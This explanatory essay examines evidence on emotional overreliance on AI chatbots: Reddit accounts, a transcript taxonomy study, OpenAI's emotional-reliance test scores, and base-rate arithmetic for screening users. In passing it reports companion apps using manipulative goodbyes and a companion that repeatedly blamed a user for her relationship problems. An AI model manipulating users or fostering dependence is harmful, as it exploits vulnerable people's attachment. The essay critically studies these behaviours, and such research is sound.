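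PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* provides some more direct evidence from an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments. Some users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, and others wrote that they had tried to quit and failed. These are standard signs of behavioural addiction. But people who post about being addicted are not typical users, and nobody examined them to confirm the addiction.

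Both sides could be right about different people. The 12 studies failed to demonstrate addiction, but that doesn't show it is absent. The Reddit posts suggest that a few people have a serious problem, though it is unknown how many of them meet clinical criteria. A person who has tried to stop three times and failed could use help, whatever psychologists call the problem.

### Counting overreliance in transcripts

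In their November 2026 taxonomy of reliance and overreliance, Nguyen and colleagues use "overreliance" for emotional reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They list 14 behaviours that may show it and, separately, 35 possible harms. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers ask whether the behaviours are associated with harm, instead of assuming that they are.

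After pure role-play was excluded, three to five people read each of the remaining 114 transcripts, which came from 110 adults. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and a harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5%.

The 63.2% does not mean that most of these users were overreliant. Sharing details of one's private life or treating the AI as a genuine companion made up 62% of all the behaviours the readers recorded. In one example of the latter, a user asked the AI about its "life as a spy". Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

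Some of the harms are doubtful too. The list of harms includes attachment and dependency, which are bound to overlap somewhat with behaviours such as emotional dependence on the AI. In one example of dependency, the woman with the chatbot called Lexa thanks it for making her feel better. In another case, a user grew frustrated with a companion that kept blaming her for her relationship problems and told it she didn't need rescuing. The readers reasonably recorded a harm, but she also showed that she could overrule the companion.

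Just five of the study's transcripts contained 61% of the messages with a sign of overreliance. This fits the pattern in ChatGPT and Claude data of a few very involved users among many casual ones.

The study provides much less evidence about change over time. Among the 63 people whose chat histories had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, which is too short to show a friendship fading.

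Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the behaviours automatically. The models did well enough on 12 of the 14 but failed completely on the other two, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to others and returning compulsively. Those two are among the closest to capture, but the first appeared only five times and the second only once, so the models had very few examples to find.

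The successful results came from test sets in which one message in five contained the behaviour. In the real transcripts, claims of exclusivity appeared in about one message in 800. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 127 false alarms, compared with only 16 real claims in the transcripts.

### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. The audit of goodbyes by De Freitas and his co-authors works as a benchmark for companion apps, and Kirk and colleagues' scoring of 100 models does the same for relationship-seeking. OpenAI has its own tests of whether ChatGPT follows the company's rules when a user shows signs of emotional reliance.

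OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes rules that separate healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. For example, if a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model should be friendly but encourage contact with people. Since October 2025, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models.

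In the first results, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5's score on difficult conversations improved from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. Clinicians who compared replies to 507 such conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o.

But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they judged. With that much disagreement about what a good reply is, a score of 97.6% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's rules, and it is still unclear whether those rules are the best ones.

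Dependence develops over many messages, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a newer test in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and tries to draw out replies that break rules. The score is the share of replies that break none. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, or about one bad reply in 26, compared with 0.989, or about one in 91, for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not consider the difference statistically significant, and it saw no increase in bad replies in trials with real users.

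OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 version of its test for this behavior.

These tests all examine the assistant's side of the table of markers. Simulated users have no real friendships that could suffer, so the tests can't show whether a model that passes them leaves real people better off. OpenAI also has a system for recognising risks that become clear only over time. It focuses on self-harm and harm to others, though emotional dependence also builds gradually.

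### Screening a billion users

A company would find it difficult to scan everyone's conversations for signs of trouble and step in automatically, because such trouble is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that these estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

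Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. By July 2026, ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). If the share has stayed the same, that would be 1.5 million people.

Suppose a company builds a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It catches 80% of the people who have the problem and correctly clears 95% of those who don't. For every million users, the results would look like this:

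| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| No heightened attachment | 49,925 | 948,575 | 998,500 |
| **Total** | 51,125 | 948,875 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,200 of the 51,125 people the detector flags, or 2.3%, are real cases. Among a billion users, it would raise almost 50 million false alarms a week. OpenAI likewise compares its own measurements to tests for rare diseases that flag more healthy people than sick ones.

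OpenAI's system presumably raises far fewer false alarms than this invented detector, because a system that wrongly flagged 5% of users could hardly have produced an estimate of 0.15% without a large correction. But if 0.15% is simply the share of users it flagged, some of them were flagged wrongly too. Heightened attachment is also not the same as capture, so even a correctly flagged user may be fine.

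At this prevalence, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.88% for half the people it flags to be real cases. A second test could help. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, 28% of the people flagged by both would be real cases. In practice, the mistakes would often be related. For example, a novelist writing a love story would probably be flagged by both tests.

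Screening only people who are already at higher risk works better. In a group where 5% have the problem, such as people who have written that they tried to stop and couldn't, the original detector would be right a little under half the time when it flagged someone. The 5% is a guess, but the example shows how much the detector's reliability depends on whom the company screens.

How much the errors matter depends on what the company does when the detector flags someone. The detector raises about 42 false alarms for each real case it finds. If the intervention helps one real case in ten, about 416 people receive it needlessly for every person it helps. That may be acceptable if the intervention is a friendly question the user can ignore. It would be much harder to justify locking people out, alerting their families or moving them to a colder model. Users of GPT-4o were angry when OpenAI switched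 their emotional conversations to a different model, and many of them had probably shown no sign of dependence.

### What might help

Warning people about the risk seems to do little, as with the banner about sycophancy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* argues that a single notice that the user is talking to a machine may not prevent attachment either, because people naturally treat a fluent speaker as having a mind. It suggests reminders during emotional exchanges instead, though this suggestion rests on argument rather than a trial.

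There is better evidence for changing how the assistant behaves. In randomised comparisons, people left sooner when the assistant said goodbye politely than when its goodbye was manipulative, and they were less sad to stop talking to a colder AI than to a warm one. A company could make such changes for everyone without having to work out who was dependent.

The benefits were narrow, however, and did not extend to loneliness or emotional health. The participants were also ordinary volunteers, and a change that slightly weakens their attachment may do nothing for someone who has relied on an AI companion for two years. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of its rules on emotional reliance by about 80%, but it has not shown that the update made users less dependent.

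Evidence about what helps people who already want to stop comes mostly from their own accounts. In the Reddit posts that PsyPost describes, deleting the app had mixed results, while some people who had been absorbed in role-play found that other hobbies helped. These accounts leave out people who recovered without posting about it and people who gave up trying.

Helping people reconnect with each other, as in the experiment from Dunn's laboratory on preparing for difficult conversations, may be more promising than restricting their use of AI assistants. An assistant that noticed someone seeing less of their friends could offer that kind of help without telling them that anything was wrong, and the offer would do very little harm if the assistant was mistaken.

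Researchers are also still working out when to intervene. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is studying court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy attachments develop. The team hopes to eventually design interventions, such as alerting users or changing how the chatbot responds.

The low base rate will also make those interventions hard to test. If researchers recruited 1,000 people flagged by the hypothetical detector, only about 23 would be real cases, too few to show whether an intervention had worked. Researchers would first have to interview people about their friends, decisions and attempts to stop to identify the real cases.
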